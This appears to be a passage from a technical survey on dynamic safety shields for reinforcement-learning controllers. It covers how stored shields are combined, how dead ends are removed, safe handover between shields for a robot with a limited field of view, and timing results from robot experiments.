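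The proof also covers only the moments when the shield acts, every 0.1 seconds. Designers can cover the time in between by enforcing a stricter rule at those moments, an approach that the framework of Reissig and colleagues supports.

Finally, the shield must correctly identify which cell the robot is in. If the robot is at 0.001 but its sensor reads −0.001, the shield looks up the forbidden cell, for which it has no allowed action. Corsi and colleagues' method assigns each state to exactly one cell. Reissig and colleagues point out that any such method is vulnerable to measurement errors, however small. They instead associate each state with every cell in which its measurement might fall and require the controller to work for all of them.

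This makes the shield more cautious. With errors of up to 0.01, a reading in [0, 0.1] could come from any position between −0.01 and 0.11. The robot might then already be in the cell that rule L forbids, so the designers would have to forbid [0, 0.1] as well. Adding the measurement error only to the successor sets is not enough. In a four-state example by Reissig and colleagues, a controller designed this way mistakes one state for another, repeats the wrong action forever and never reaches its goal.

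## During operation: combining shields once the rule is known

When the sensors detect which elementary rules apply, the shield program has to combine the stored shields into one. In Corsi and colleagues' method, the program first keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then removes the dead ends this creates.

The program has to combine the shields' sets of allowed actions before it picks a replacement. If the shields ran one after another, each would pick a replacement that suits its own rule, and a later shield could undo an earlier one's correction. Suppose a lorry blocks each lane of the toy road, so that rule A forbids L3 and rule B forbids R3. The car is at L2 and its controller proposes "keep". The shield for A changes this to "cross", which leads to R3. The shield for B changes "cross" back to "keep", and the car drives into the lorry at L3.

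### The product and its dead ends

The product of two controllers C and C' allows the actions that both allow:

(C ⊗ C')(x) = C(x) ∩ C'(x) for every state x in both domains.

The combined shield is undefined outside the shared part of the domains. With more than two controllers, the program intersects all the sets. On binary decision diagrams, this takes one "and" operation for each additional shield. Corsi and colleagues note that the second step, removing dead ends, takes most of the computation.

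The shield for rule B mirrors the one for rule A. It blocks "cross" at L2 and "keep" at R2, the two moves that lead to R3. The product of the two shields allows these actions:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane L | wait, keep, cross | keep, cross | none | forbidden | stay |
| Lane R | wait, keep, cross | keep, cross | none | forbidden | stay |

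At L2 the shield for A allows only "cross" and the shield for B allows only "keep", so no action is allowed by both. The same happens at R2. A shield that used this product unmodified would let the car drive from column 0 to column 2, where the shield would have no action to pass on or substitute. The car would not have broken either rule yet, but its next move would break at least one.

The robot has the same problem in the cell [0, 0.1] when rules L and R both apply, because their shields allow no common speed there.

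A product of two shields can fail only at a dead end, a state where the shields have no allowed action in common. The product allows an action only if both shields allow it, so every state the action might lead to lies in both shields' domains. If the shared part of the domains contains no dead ends, the product is already the finished shield.

Suppose the second lorry stands at R2 instead of R3, and call the rule that forbids R2 rule E. The shield for E blocks "cross" at L1 and "keep" at R1. In the product with the shield for A, the car can still "keep" at L1 and "cross" at R1 and L2. All eight remaining states have at least one allowed action, and the car can drive between the lorries from L0 through L1 and L2 to R3.

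Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone shielded a learned controller. Wonham and Ramadge, in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, split the legal behaviour of a system into several restrictions and found conditions under which separate supervisors can enforce them. When such supervisors conflict, Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune add a coordinating filter that makes the joint control safe and nonblocking. A dynamic shield does the same by removing dead ends.

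### Why the product contains every safe controller

The product would be a poor starting point if it had already thrown away actions that the final shield needs. Corsi and colleagues prove that it has not. Their theorem uses two definitions:

- C' is a sub-controller of C if its domain lies within the domain of C and, in every state of its own domain, it allows only actions that C also allows.
- A controller is nonblocking if it never leads the machine into a dead end, whatever the disturbance.

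Let C_G and C_H be the maximally permissive nonblocking controllers for the safe sets G and H. By the theorem, a nonblocking controller keeps the machine in G ∩ H forever if and only if it is a sub-controller of C_G ⊗ C_H.

One direction shows that every nonblocking sub-controller of the product is safe for both rules:

1. Let C be such a controller, and let the machine run under it from any state in its domain.
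2. C_G allows every action that C allows, so the machine does nothing that it could not also do under C_G. It therefore stays in G.
3. For the same reason it stays in H.
4. C is nonblocking, so the run never gets stuck, and the machine stays in G ∩ H forever.

The other direction shows that the product has lost nothing:

1. Let C be any nonblocking controller that keeps the machine in G ∩ H forever.
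2. C keeps the machine in G, so it is a safe controller for G alone.
3. C_G is maximally permissive, so it is defined wherever C is and allows every action that C allows.
4. By the same argument, C_H allows all these actions too.
5. Every action that C allows is therefore in the product, which makes C a sub-controller of it.

The shield for both rules should be as permissive as possible, so the program needs the largest nonblocking sub-controller of the product. A largest one always exists because any two nonblocking sub-controllers can be combined into one that allows every action either of them allows. The combined sub-controller is also nonblocking, since each action leads to a state where at least one of the two allows a further action. By the theorem, the largest nonblocking sub-controller is the maximally permissive controller for G ∩ H, so the program gets the same shield as if it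 had built one from scratch for the combined rule.

The mathematics for combining shields predates dynamic shields. In *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, Filiot, Jin and Raskin (2010) called the set of all safe moves in a game the player's "master plan". They proved that the master plan of a combined game stays the same if each part is first restricted to its own master plan. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that similar compositions exist for richer kinds of rules. They claim novelty only for using composition in shielding, where part of the work can be done before the rule is known.

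### What maximal permissiveness contributes

Only the second half of the proof assumes the shields are maximally permissive. The first half holds for any two safe controllers, so combining overcautious shields still gives a safe result, provided the program removes the dead ends. But that result may forbid far more actions than necessary, or even all of them.

Take rules A and E again, which forbid L3 and R2. Suppose that for each rule the designers had stored a controller with a single action per state, as engineers do when they compress ordinary controllers:

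- For rule A, the car must use lane R, so it crosses if it is in lane L and keeps to its lane otherwise.
- For rule E, the car must use lane L, so it crosses if it is in lane R and keeps to its lane otherwise.

Each controller is safe for its own rule, but their product is empty in every state before column 4. At L0, for example, the first allows only "cross" and the second only "keep". The road is still passable, as the product of the full shields showed. The route through L1, L2 and R3 uses lane L and then lane R, but each one-action controller excludes part of it.

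For continuous systems, the shields are maximally permissive only relative to the grid. The theorem still applies because the grid model is finite, so the combined shield is also the most permissive one that the grid can support. Combining shields therefore loses no permissiveness beyond what the grid has already removed.

### Removing the dead ends

Deleting the dead ends once is not sufficient, because states that led only to them then become dead ends themselves. The ordinary backward computation already handles such chains, so Corsi and colleagues reuse it on a modified model:

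1. Add an artificial bad state ⊥ to the model.
2. Where the product allows action u in cell q, keep the successors as they were, so that F'(q, u) = F(q, u).
3. Redirect every other action to the bad state, so that F'(q, u) = {⊥}. From ⊥, every action leads back to ⊥.
4. Run the backward computation with all cells except ⊥ as the safe set.

In the modified model, a controller avoids ⊥ exactly when it uses only actions that the product allows and always has at least one such action available. The controllers that avoid ⊥ are therefore the nonblocking sub-controllers of the product. The backward computation returns the most permissive of these, which is the one required.

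For rules A and B on the road, the computation starts with all ten states and proceeds as follows:

1. At L3 and R3 the product is undefined, and at L2 and R2 it allows nothing. All actions in these four states lead to ⊥, so the first round removes them.
2. At L1 and R1, "keep" and "cross" both lead to column 2, which is gone. The second round removes L1 and R1.
3. At L0 and R0, "keep" and "cross" lead to column 1, which is now gone too, but "wait" leaves the car where it is. The cars in column 4 can stay there. The third round removes nothing, and the computation ends.

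The domain of the combined shield is L0, R0, L4 and R4:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane L | wait | removed | removed | forbidden | stay |
| Lane R | wait | removed | removed | forbidden | stay |

If the car is already at column 1 when its sensors detect both lorries, it is outside this domain, and no combination of the shields can help it.

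After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the controller can stay safe for at least k moves. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) proves this by induction for safety games in general, though it counts 2k steps because it counts the environment's moves separately. A car at L2 has no allowed move left, so that state is removed in the first round. A car at L1 has one allowed move, which takes it to column 2, so that state is removed in the second round.

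When there are disturbances, an action is ruled out if any of its possible outcomes is a dead end. Filiot and colleagues illustrate this with two small games that share two opening moves. After one of these moves, one possible reply from the environment leads to a position where the two games have no move in common. The combined master plan therefore has to drop that opening move and keep only the other, even though the environment may never choose that reply.

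The program can sometimes tell that a state is lost without this computation. If a state is outside the domain of even one elementary shield, it is also outside the combined domain, because a controller that satisfies all the rules satisfies each of them. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), which builds programs from lists of requirements on finite sequences of events, also solves each requirement separately before it combines the resulting strategies. The harder case is when each requirement can be met on its own, as in column 1 of the road, because the strategies must then be combined to determine whether all the requirements can be met together.

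### Where the saving comes from

Corsi and colleagues argue that starting from the product is usually better than ignoring the stored shields and running the backward computation on the combined rule. The work in each round is proportional to the number of transitions in the model, and starting from the product lets the program ignore all transitions that lead to ⊥. With fewer transitions, the computation also tends to need fewer rounds, so the two reductions in work multiply.

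The hot-water tank shows how the second saving arises. "Never overflow" and "never run dry" can be treated as two elementary rules. Computing the combined shield from scratch takes three rounds, two to remove states and one to confirm the result. The stored shields already contain the results of these rounds. Their product has no dead ends, because one rule restricts the valve when the tank is nearly full and the other when it is nearly empty. Starting from the product therefore takes two rounds, one to discard the states outside its domain and one to confirm the result. If the valve had to keep its setting for 30 seconds, the computation from scratch would take 30 rounds, while the product would still need two.

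The road with rules A and B is a much less favourable case. Its model has 20 transitions. A computation from scratch uses 16 of them, because it can ignore the four that start at L3 and R3. The product has 12, because the stored shields have also blocked the four moves from column 2 to column 3. Both computations remove column 2 in their first round and column 1 in their second, and need a third to confirm the result. Rule A alone leaves a way past in lane R and rule B alone leaves one in lane L, so neither shield excluded any state before column 3, and nearly all the pruning still happens during operation.

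Advance computation therefore saves the most when each rule has far-reaching consequences by itself and the rules hardly affect one another, and the least when the danger comes from the combination of rules. On the robot's map, a lone post in open ground is an example of the first case. A gap between two obstacles that is too narrow for the grid is an example of the second, because each elementary rule covers only one cell.

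There is also a limit to how much time a smaller model can save. According to *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015), a program can find the maximally permissive controller for simple safety rules in time proportional to the number of transitions. For such a program, the number of rounds no longer matters much, and the product saves time only by removing transitions.

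Experiments with circuits confirm that the saving is not guaranteed. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, looked for controllers that set some of a circuit's inputs so that an error signal never switches on, whatever happens at the other inputs. Their program splits the error condition into parts, solves each part and intersects the solutions. It then treats every transition outside the intersection as an error and runs the backward computation again, which is the same construction as in a dynamic shield. They also tested a variant that merges the parts two at a time and one that passes newly discovered losing states back to the separate parts. The table shows how many problems each method solved:

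| Problems | Total | Undivided method | Intersect all parts | Merge in pairs | Pass results back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 75 | 36 | 75 | not reported | not reported |
| Washing system | 256 | 132 | 152 | not reported | not reported |
| Load balancing | 68 | 38 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Generalized buffer | 46 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| AMBA bus arbiter | 108 | 106 | 84 | 76 | 93 |

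Splitting helped in four of the five groups and did harm in the last. Brenguier and colleagues recommend running all the methods in parallel.

These counts do not carry over directly to shields. A dynamic shield has the advantage of solving the separate parts before operation, whereas the circuit programs had to solve them within the measured time. But the circuit parts were often easy because each depended on only a few variables. For example, one entry of a matrix product depends on a single row and a single column. The robot's elementary rules all involve the same position and heading, so splitting them brings no such benefit.

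Shields are stored as diagrams, and combining them may take further computing resources because the intersection of many sets of allowed actions can be irregular and need a large diagram. Brenguier and colleagues therefore chose which parts to merge partly by the size of the resulting diagram. But in the robot experiments of Corsi and colleagues, combining the stored shields was almost always faster than starting from scratch.

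### More than two rules at once

When many rules have been revealed, the program can form the product of all the shields and remove the dead ends once, as Corsi and colleagues do. It can also add the shields one at a time, removing the dead ends after each addition. The theorem guarantees the same final shield either way, because each intermediate result is the maximally permissive shield for the rules combined so far.

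The order of combination can greatly affect the time taken, however. Filiot and colleagues compared three orders on the controller for a data buffer, which they made harder by adding receivers. With three receivers, combining everything at once took 7.3 seconds, merging in pairs took 36.3, and an order chosen by hand took 7.0. With seven receivers, combining everything at once took about 2,311 seconds and the hand-chosen order about 1,651, while merging in pairs ran out of time. No order was fastest in every case. With two receivers, all three finished in under a second, and combining everything at once was slightly faster than the others.

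Combining shields step by step is useful when rules arrive one at a time. Suppose three of the warehouse's eight doors are shut and the program has already built the shield for them. When a fourth door shuts, the program only has to combine the current shield with the stored shield for that door. Opening a door is harder to handle because an intersection does not record which rule removed an action, so the program has to recombine the elementary shields of the doors that are still shut. The robot faces this problem constantly because its cells move with it, and an obstacle may be in a different cell a moment later.

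The program could also save work by considering only the current state and those the machine may reach from it. A shield only needs to cover these states, but the backward computation covers the whole grid. Filiot and colleagues describe a forward search that starts from a given state, follows only the moves that the separate solutions allow, and passes information about dead ends back along the path. They prove that it finds the correct master plan for all reachable states. In their tests, they used backward computation for the separate parts and the forward search to combine them. Corsi and colleagues use backward computation for both phases.

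### Choosing the replacement action

When the combined shield has to replace an action, it may have only one alternative, as at column 0 of the blocked road.

Where several remain, Corsi and colleagues take the nearest one. The robot's actions are pairs (v, a) of a speed and a turning rate, so the Euclidean distance between two of them is

√((v − v')² + (a − a')²).

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one is a rule of thumb for preserving the intended effect of the learned controller's action. The safety guarantee does not depend on this choice, and neither does minimal intervention, which restricts when a shield may replace an action but not how much the replacement may differ from the original.

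Choosing the safe action numerically closest to the proposed one can produce odd results, because a small difference in numbers can be a large difference in effect. Suppose the controller proposes driving straight ahead at full speed, (0.4, 0), and the shield has to choose between reversing at full speed, (−0.4, 0), and driving on while turning at a rate of 1, (0.4, 1). The distances are 0.8 and 1, so the shield puts the robot into reverse, although a slight turn would have kept it moving forward. Designers could rescale the two numbers, but they would have to decide how much turning should count as equal to a given change in speed. For actions that are not numbers, such as "keep" and "cross", they would have to invent a distance.

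Even with a sensible distance measure, choosing the nearest safe action takes only the current step into account. Suppose the robot's goal lies behind a wall, and near the wall the shield allows it either to stand still, (0, 0), or to turn away slowly, (0.2, 1). If the controller proposes (0.4, 0), the shield chooses standing still, which is at a distance of 0.4, over turning away, at about 1.02. At the next step the robot is in much the same place, so the controller proposes the same action, the shield makes the same substitution, and the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. Corsi and colleagues do not claim that the nearest action is optimal in the long run. They report that the robot sometimes got stuck in their simulations, and describe this as a known issue in shielding.

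Related filters for continuous control raise the same concern. They typically solve a small optimization problem at every moment to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) examines when such a filter can bring a system to rest at the edge of its safe set, or make its state grow without bound, even though the original controller would have steered it to its target. Several constraints are harder to analyze than one because the system may switch between combinations of active constraints as it moves. A dynamic shield usually enforces many rules at once, and the set of rules changes, so a replacement action that works well under one shield may leave the system in a poor position under the next.

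## Changing shields while the system is moving

A new shield can be correct for the newly revealed rule and still fail to protect the system, because its guarantee covers only the states in its domain. This happens on the toy road if the car follows the shield for rule A to column 1 and only then detects the second lorry, at R3. The car is then outside the combined shield's domain, so that shield cannot keep it safe, even though every action the car took was safe under the rule known at the time.

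A handover is safe only if the machine's state at the switch is in the new shield's domain. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the same condition for robots whose safe set depends on their latest observation. Derajić points out that a robot can fail this condition even if its sensors reveal each obstacle while the robot can still avoid it, because avoiding the new obstacle may be incompatible with avoiding the old ones. For example, the car at column 1 can avoid either L3 or R3, but not both. The program therefore has to check the condition at every update or keep an extra safety margin.

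### Loosening and tightening

Switching to a more permissive rule is always safe, for any machine. Suppose the safe set G lies inside a larger safe set G'. Any controller that keeps the machine in G forever also keeps it in G', so the domain for G lies inside the domain for G'. A machine under the shield for G is therefore already in the new domain when the rule changes to G'. Switching from G' to G can fail, because the machine may be in a state that belongs to the domain for G' but not to the domain for G.

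It suggests an order in which to enforce uncertain rules. The shield can start by enforcing every elementary rule that might apply and drop each one when the sensors rule it out. If Dₜ is the domain at time t, then

D₀ ⊆ D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …

A machine that starts in D₀ is never stranded and always obeys the true rule, because the shield drops only rules that do not apply. If a shield starts with the confirmed rules and adds others later, its domains shrink and it has no such guarantee. Feng and colleagues require that knowledge of the dynamics only enlarge the set of safe states, which serves the same purpose.

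Suppose the car is at L0, rule A is confirmed, and rule B is still possible. The shield enforces both rules, so the car waits. If the camera shows that R3 is clear, the program switches to the shield for A and the car may set off. If it shows a lorry, the program keeps the current shield.

Waiting works only if the information reaches the machine where it waits. A car that can detect only two columns ahead cannot determine from column 0 whether R3 is clear, so it waits forever. Enforcing every possible rule may also leave no safe state to start from, as on the robot's map, so the robot needs some ground already known to be free.

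Shields that tolerate risk have the same asymmetry. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that such a shield could lower its risk threshold when the agent's new behaviour brings it near unsafe regions, and raise it as the agent becomes more proficient. But if the lowest achievable risk in some state is 4 per cent, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 per cent leaves no permitted action there. Pranger and Könighofer's tool then allows the lowest-risk actions, so the machine keeps running, but at a risk above the threshold.

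### Treating unseen ground as forbidden

A robot in unfamiliar terrain can follow the loosening order if it treats all unseen ground as an obstacle. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) built a safety controller this way in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*. The robot starts in a small area known to be free and adds all the free ground its sensors reveal. If obstacles stand still and the sensors make no errors, neither the known free ground nor the safe set ever shrinks.

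The old safe set remains valid while the program computes a new one, so a slow update restricts the robot more than necessary but does not endanger it. This was useful because a full recomputation took 21 to 52 seconds on average in simulations. Starting from the previous solution and updating it only where new information mattered cut this to 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. The faster method wrongly excluded at most about half a per cent of the states.

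Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the safety controller with a learned planner in a simulated building. Without the controller, the planner drove the robot into a door that blocked most of its view. With the controller, the robot turned in place near the doorway until it had seen more of the surroundings, then drove through.

Corsi and colleagues apply the same principle to the square that their robot can see. They surround the square with a forbidden strip, called a fence, which represents everything beyond sensor range. In their experiments, the fence is 0.3 units thick and the robot moves at most 0.05 units along either axis in one step, so it cannot jump over the fence. If the robot is in the shield's domain, it can stay forever within the square it currently sees, whatever lies beyond.

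### Why a fence is not enough

The fence moves with the robot, so a change of view can tighten the shield. As the robot drives forward, its square gains ground in front and loses ground behind. The shield keeps no record of the lost ground and treats it as part of the fence. The new shield therefore forbids manoeuvres that need this ground, even though they were safe under the old one.

For example, a shuttle might run on a straight track divided into numbered cells. It moves one cell per step and cannot stop. After each reversal, it must travel at least three cells before it can reverse again, so it needs four free cells in a row to keep moving back and forth. It sees two cells in each direction. The shuttle starts at cell 0, moving right, having moved one cell since its last reversal, and there is an obstacle at cell 3.

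| Shuttle's position | Cells in view | Free cells in view | Does the new shield's domain contain the shuttle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, moving right | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | yes |
| 1, moving right | −1 to 3 | −1 to 2 | yes |
| 2, moving right | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2, and 4 | no |
| 1, moving left | −1 to 3 | −1 to 2 | yes |

At cell 2, the shuttle has to turn back and travel to cell −1. That cell is free, and the shuttle saw it one step earlier, but it is now out of view and counts as fence, so the new shield has an empty domain. The shuttle would avoid this problem if it kept a record of the free cells it had seen, as in the method of Bajcsy and colleagues.

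Corsi and colleagues illustrate the failure with a robot that needs its whole visible area for a manoeuvre. After the robot takes one step to the right, an obstacle comes into view and the new shield's domain is empty.

The grid can also cause failures. Its cells move with the robot, so an obstacle that filled one cell on the old map may overlap two or four cells on the new one and block a gap that was open.

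### Keeping the old shield until the new one fits

Corsi and colleagues solve the problem by keeping the old shield in use until the new one's domain contains the robot. Their program stores the map in use, the shield computed for it, and the robot's position on that map. It works as follows:

1. At the start, compute the shield for the first view. If its domain does not contain the robot, report failure, because the robot is not safe to begin with.
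2. At every later step, compute the shield for the current view.
3. If the new domain contains the robot, which is at the origin of the new map, switch to the new map and shield.
4. Otherwise, keep the old map and shield, and update the robot's position on the old map.
5. Allow the actions that the shield in use permits at the stored position.

The handover fails when the shuttle is at cell 2, so the shield computed at cell 1 stays in use and sends the shuttle back left. One step later the shuttle is at cell 1, which is in the new shield's domain, so the handover succeeds.

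While an old shield is in use, the program has to track how far the robot has moved since the old map was made. It cannot do this by adding up the commanded movements, because a disturbance of 0.01 units per step could move the robot a whole cell within ten steps.

Corsi and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound if all obstacles are stationary, including those not yet seen. Whatever permitted action the robot takes and whatever disturbance occurs, its next state is safe, and the procedure will permit at least one action there, whatever the new view reveals. The proof follows the robot through one step:

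1. The robot is in the domain of the shield in use.
2. Every action that this shield permits leads to a state in the same domain. That state is clear of the obstacles on the stored map and inside the stored square. The obstacles have not moved, so the map is still accurate and the state really is safe.
3. If the handover then succeeds, the robot is in the new shield's domain, where at least one action is permitted by definition.
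4. If the handover fails, the robot is still in the old shield's domain, and the old shield has no dead ends, so it also permits at least one action.
5. In both cases the robot is in the domain of the shield in use, and the argument applies again to the next step.

The old shield does not account for obstacles that have come into view since it was computed. This is safe because those obstacles lie outside the old square, and the old shield keeps the robot inside that square. The robot could therefore continue under the old shield if the new one were not ready in time, although the published procedure computes the new shield before the robot acts.

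### If obstacles move or are hidden

The proof fails at its second step if obstacles can move. Suppose a door closes at cell −1 while the shuttle is at cell 2. The old shield still sends the shuttle left, but only three free cells remain, so a collision is unavoidable. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

The safe set can be kept from shrinking even among moving obstacles that the robot has not seen. *OA-MPC* (2022), a planning method for robots with a partly blocked view, computes where a hidden obstacle could be at each future moment. Each new measurement can only rule out some of these places, so as the robot updates its predictions, the safe set for a given future moment can grow but not shrink. A plan made earlier therefore stays valid, but each time the robot extends it further into the future, the new last step needs a separate argument.

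Even within the square, a wall can hide obstacles from the sensors. Bajcsy and colleagues treat hidden ground as unseen and therefore forbidden. A dynamic shield could do the same by selecting the elementary rule of every hidden cell, but this would make the map more restrictive.

Corsi and colleagues point to *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (Nayak, Egidio and colleagues, 2023) for a more advanced handover. Its method requires a specification that includes the possible changes of context. Low-level controllers provide regions where the system can remain and larger regions from which it can reach them. These regions become positions in a finite game, and a high-level strategy for that game selects moves that prepare for a change of context, so the handover is planned from the start. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends the approach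 to systems with disturbances. In a robot navigation problem with static and moving surroundings, it found solutions from a larger set of states than the earlier method.

### What the caution costs

Corsi and colleagues describe their solution as the most conservative one. The robot must always be able to stay within its field of view, even if the ground beyond is empty. For a fast vehicle, this is effectively a speed limit. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, and 32 metres to stop from 16 metres per second. If it cannot turn aside and its sensors reach 20 metres, this requirement limits it to about 12.6 metres per second, even on an empty road.

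Caution can also cause detours. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) simulates a fixed-speed vehicle whose goal is straight ahead, behind a narrow dead end just beyond sensor range. A planner that assumes unseen ground is free of obstacles would tend to drive into the dead end and crash. The cautious planner first makes tight loops near the start, gradually explores more ground, and reaches the goal by a longer route.

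A safety filter can delay a robot without making its path much longer. *SAFTER* (2026) tested learned policies with safety filters on obstacle layouts that were not used in training. Its own filter, which checks whether the robot could still recover, produced paths broadly similar in length to those produced by filters that consider only the current state, but travel times were generally longer. These figures cover only successful runs, so they exclude robots that never arrived.

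The handover theorem guarantees that the robot always has a safe action, but not that it makes progress. A shuttle could move back and forth between cells −1 and 2 forever and still always have a safe action. The robot also cannot leave the old square as long as handovers keep failing. Corsi and colleagues do not report how often their simulated robots got stuck, or why. The cause could be failed handovers, gaps closed by the grid, or the repeated choice of the same replacement action.

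Missing terrain information is a less likely cause, at least for the controller. The learned controller in these experiments had the whole map, and only the shield was limited to the square. This difference may even have contributed to the problem, because the controller will keep proposing a route from its full map while the shield's coarser map shows that route as blocked.

Recording free ground would make handovers fail less often. But the elementary rules cover only the square around the robot, and doubling the square's width would increase the number of rules from 400 to 1,600.

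### What a changing shield does to the learned policy

A dynamic shield may permit different actions in the same state when the rule changes. Under the handover procedure, two robots in the same place with the same view may also have different permitted actions, because one is still using an older shield.

Changing the shield matters most if the policy is still learning. The usual convergence argument requires the shield's corrections to stay fixed, and including the rule in the state is one way to restore it. "At L2 with no lorry" and "at L2 with a lorry at L3" are then different states, each with a fixed set of actions. If the rules change according to fixed probabilities, this is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the robot has far too many possible maps to learn about each one separately, so its policy would have to generalize from the maps it meets in training. The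 state would also have to include the shield in use, since the current view does not always determine which shield that is.

A related line of work gives the policy the list of permitted actions. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) models problems in which the available actions are drawn at random at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019), the policy receives the available set as an input, and the best policy takes the highest-ranked action in it. The program estimates the value of the next state using only the actions available there. Both models assume that at least one action is always available, which the handover theorem ensures. But in the 2018 model, the probability of each set depends only on the current state and not on earlier sets, whereas a lorry that blocks a lane now will probably still block it a second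 later.

A policy trained under one shield may also be poorly prepared for another. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that agents can come to depend on a safety filter and perform badly without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested the effect of removing the filter after training, using three simulated vehicles and four obstacles. The policy from one learning algorithm then collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, and the policy from another in 8 per cent. Adding a training term for imitating the filtered controller eliminated these collisions, but with 16 vehicles, policies trained this way still collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes.

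Switching shields is less dangerous than removing the shield, because the new shield still blocks unsafe actions. The likely harm is to performance. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on demonstrations, explains that a filter changes the actions the robot carries out and therefore the states it reaches, which may be missing from the training data. It recommends more diverse demonstrations because these states are hard to predict. If the shield varies, the training data would have to cover the states reached under many shields.

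*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) offers a bound on the lost performance. Let J be the expected total reward when each later step counts for a factor γ less, and let ε be the most that any single action can change this total compared with the policy's usual behaviour. If δ limits how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

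J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)².

The bound is too loose to be very useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, even though the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 when the reward is at most 1 per step. It also does not apply to a controller that always proposes a single action, because δ is infinite whenever a shield substitutes an action that the controller would never choose.

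Most experiments with changing shields involve changes unrelated to the safety rule. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy learns to earn reward while a separate program is still learning the filter. The policy trains on fresh experience collected through the current filter, so it can adapt to the filter's interventions, but the learned filter is an approximation and has no guarantee. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) lets the agent adjust the shield's parameters. In simulation, robots using this method reached more goals than robots with conventional shields and collided less often than robots that had to learn the safety constraints, but they still had some collisions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports fewer violations with competitive task performance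 when the simulated dynamics differ from those in training.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the case of a changing rule. In its experiments, a simulated driver trains for 20,000 steps while driving conditions change frequently. One version uses a shield whose safety rule depends on the current conditions, though this shield relies on predicted risk rather than a proof. The study records hazards by the time elapsed since the last change, which can show whether accidents cluster just after a switch, a pattern that an average over the whole run would hide. Corsi and colleagues tested controllers that were already trained, so their experiments do not show how a policy would learn under a dynamic shield.

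## What is gained by computing in advance, and what it costs

Designers can choose how much of a dynamic shield to compute before operation. They can prepare a finished shield for every rule in the family, so that the program only has to look up the right one, or prepare none and have the program run the whole backward computation each time the rule changes. Corsi and colleagues do part of the work in advance, storing one shield for each elementary rule and combining these during operation.

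Preparing every rule is sensible if the family is small. On the coarsest grid in the robot experiment, the 400 elementary shields took one minute to compute, or 0.15 seconds each on average. The table applies this rate to lists of different lengths:

| Elementary rules | Time for the elementary shields | Time for a shield for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 seconds | 38 seconds (256 shields) |
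| 20 | 3 seconds | 44 hours (about a million shields) |
| 30 | 4.5 seconds | 5 years (about a billion shields) |
| 400 | 1 minute | out of reach (2.6 × 10¹²⁰ shields) |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because a shield for many obstacles involves less regular sets and takes longer to compute. Even so, the designers of the warehouse with eight doors could prepare all 256 shields in advance, so nothing would need to be combined during operation. With 20 elementary rules, storage becomes a problem too. A plain table for one shield on this grid takes about 89 kilobytes, so a million of them would need about 94 gigabytes before compression.

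### The robot experiment

The robot is a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car with a position (x, y) and a heading θ. Every τ = 0.1 seconds the controller chooses a speed v and a turning rate a, and the robot moves as follows:

x' = x + v · cos θ · τ + w₁
y' = y + v · sin θ · τ + w₂
θ' = θ + a · τ + w₃

The speeds, the disturbances w₁ and w₂, and the fenced square that the shield can observe are the same as in the earlier examples. The turning rates run from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and w₃ is at most 0.02 radians in either direction.

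Corsi and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and gave it the whole map. They generated 70 random tasks of this kind and, at each of three grid sizes, compared the dynamic shield with one that recomputed everything at each step. They ran both shields on a personal computer with an Intel Core Ultra 7 255U processor and 32 GB of memory, using a prototype built on Mascot-SDS, an existing tool for computing controllers on grids.

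The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes. In the table, the numbers of rules and cells follow from the cell sizes, rounded up at the edges and without the fence:

| Cell size (x, y, heading) | Elementary rules | Cells in the model | Time to build the model | Time for the elementary shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 400 | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 625 | 16,250 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
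| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 1,156 | 36,992 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

The finest grid had 4.4 times as many cells as the coarsest, and its model took 4.4 times as long to build. The elementary shields took 9.4 times as long to compute, because a finer grid has more elementary rules and each shield covers more cells. Shields therefore take up a larger share of the preparation time as the grid is refined.

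During operation, the dynamic shield's average time per step ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, depending on the task. It was almost always faster than recomputation, and its advantage grew as the grid became finer. On the finest grid, it was up to five times faster.

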